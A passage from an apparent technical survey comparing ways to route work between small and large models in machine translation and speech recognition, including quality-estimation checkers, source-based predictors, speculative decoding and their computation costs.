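Decoding first lets a good judge see an omission or a wrong word instead of guessing whether one will occur. In Luo and colleagues' table, knowing the small model's true quality gives an improvement of 16.73 points, far more than any prediction. They report the same improvement for a version of their router that decodes first and checks the translation. Because the two figures are identical, and the true quality comes from comparing the translation with a reference, 16.73 is best treated as an upper limit for a real checker.

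Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Smart, not Hard*, translated every text with the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, scored the translations with a COMET-family quality estimation model that needs no reference translation, and retranslated the texts with the lowest scores using the 70-billion-parameter version. By an automatic metric, the combination matched the large model alone when the large model retranslated 50% to 60% of the texts. By human ratings of 500 texts each in Spanish and Japanese, retranslating 30% to 50% was enough to make the difference statistically insignificant, although a small loss could go undetected in a sample of that size.

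The large model produced the better translation for only 43% of the texts, so it didn't have to translate all of them. Choosing texts by length or by the small model's confidence worked about as well as choosing at random. Farinhas and colleagues didn't test a trained predictor that reads only the source.

If c is the cost of the checker, decoding first costs s + c + fL. It is cheaper than using the large model alone as long as

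f < 1 − (s + c) / L

Farinhas and colleagues approximate computation by the number of parameters. The limit is 1 − 7.5/70, or 89%, with a checker of 0.5 billion parameters, and 75% with one of 10.5 billion.

The small model here uses only a tenth as much computation as the large one, so skipping it saves little. With the smaller checker, retranslating half of the texts takes 61% as much computation as using the large model for everything. Predicting first would take 55% if the prediction required no computation and were as accurate as the checker. If the predictor had to send more than about 56% of the texts to the large model to reach the same quality, decoding first would use less computation. The small Whisper model uses almost half as much computation as the large one, so a predictor can make more mistakes there and still save computation.

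Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *Combining the Best of Both Worlds* and found that predicting from the source gave better translations. They combined a conventional translation system with a large language model, which handled roughly 22% to 31% of the sentences. From Chinese to English, choosing between the systems based on the source gave an average quality score of 78.81, compared with 77.58 when the choice was based on a score for the first translation. From English to Chinese, the averages were 83.62 and 81.80. They point out that one can't tell from a low score for the first translation whether the language model would do better. They give formulas for the computation required rather than measured times, so the comparison is stronger evidence about quality than about speed.

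Some systems can also reuse the small model's output. In speculative decoding, the large model checks blocks of tokens from the small one, much as in Zhou and colleagues' system. A lossy version also accepts some tokens that the large model wouldn't have chosen. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) reports that lossy decoding with blocks of three tokens matched the quality of a large T5's summaries and took 85% as long. With blocks of seven, it saved almost no time at that quality because the large model rejected too many tokens. The paper's method, which combines speculative decoding with routing rules, did better at every speed. Such methods weaken the case for predicting quality first, since the small model's work is no longer wasted when the large model takes over.

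A system can also postpone its decision until after decoding if the prediction is unclear. In *Selective Invocation for Multilingual ASR*, Xue, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model to transcribe easy recordings itself and call a stronger recogniser for difficult ones. For recordings in between, it writes a transcript and uses its confidence to decide whether to call the stronger recogniser. On audiobooks in seven languages, the model alone had a WER of 7.86%, and calling the stronger recogniser for every recording reduced this to 6.08%. The combined system reached 6.40% with calls for 57.6% of the recordings, while random calls at the same rate gave 6.85%. Removing the middle category left the WER almost the same (6.39%) but raised the share of recordings that needed a call to 66.0%.
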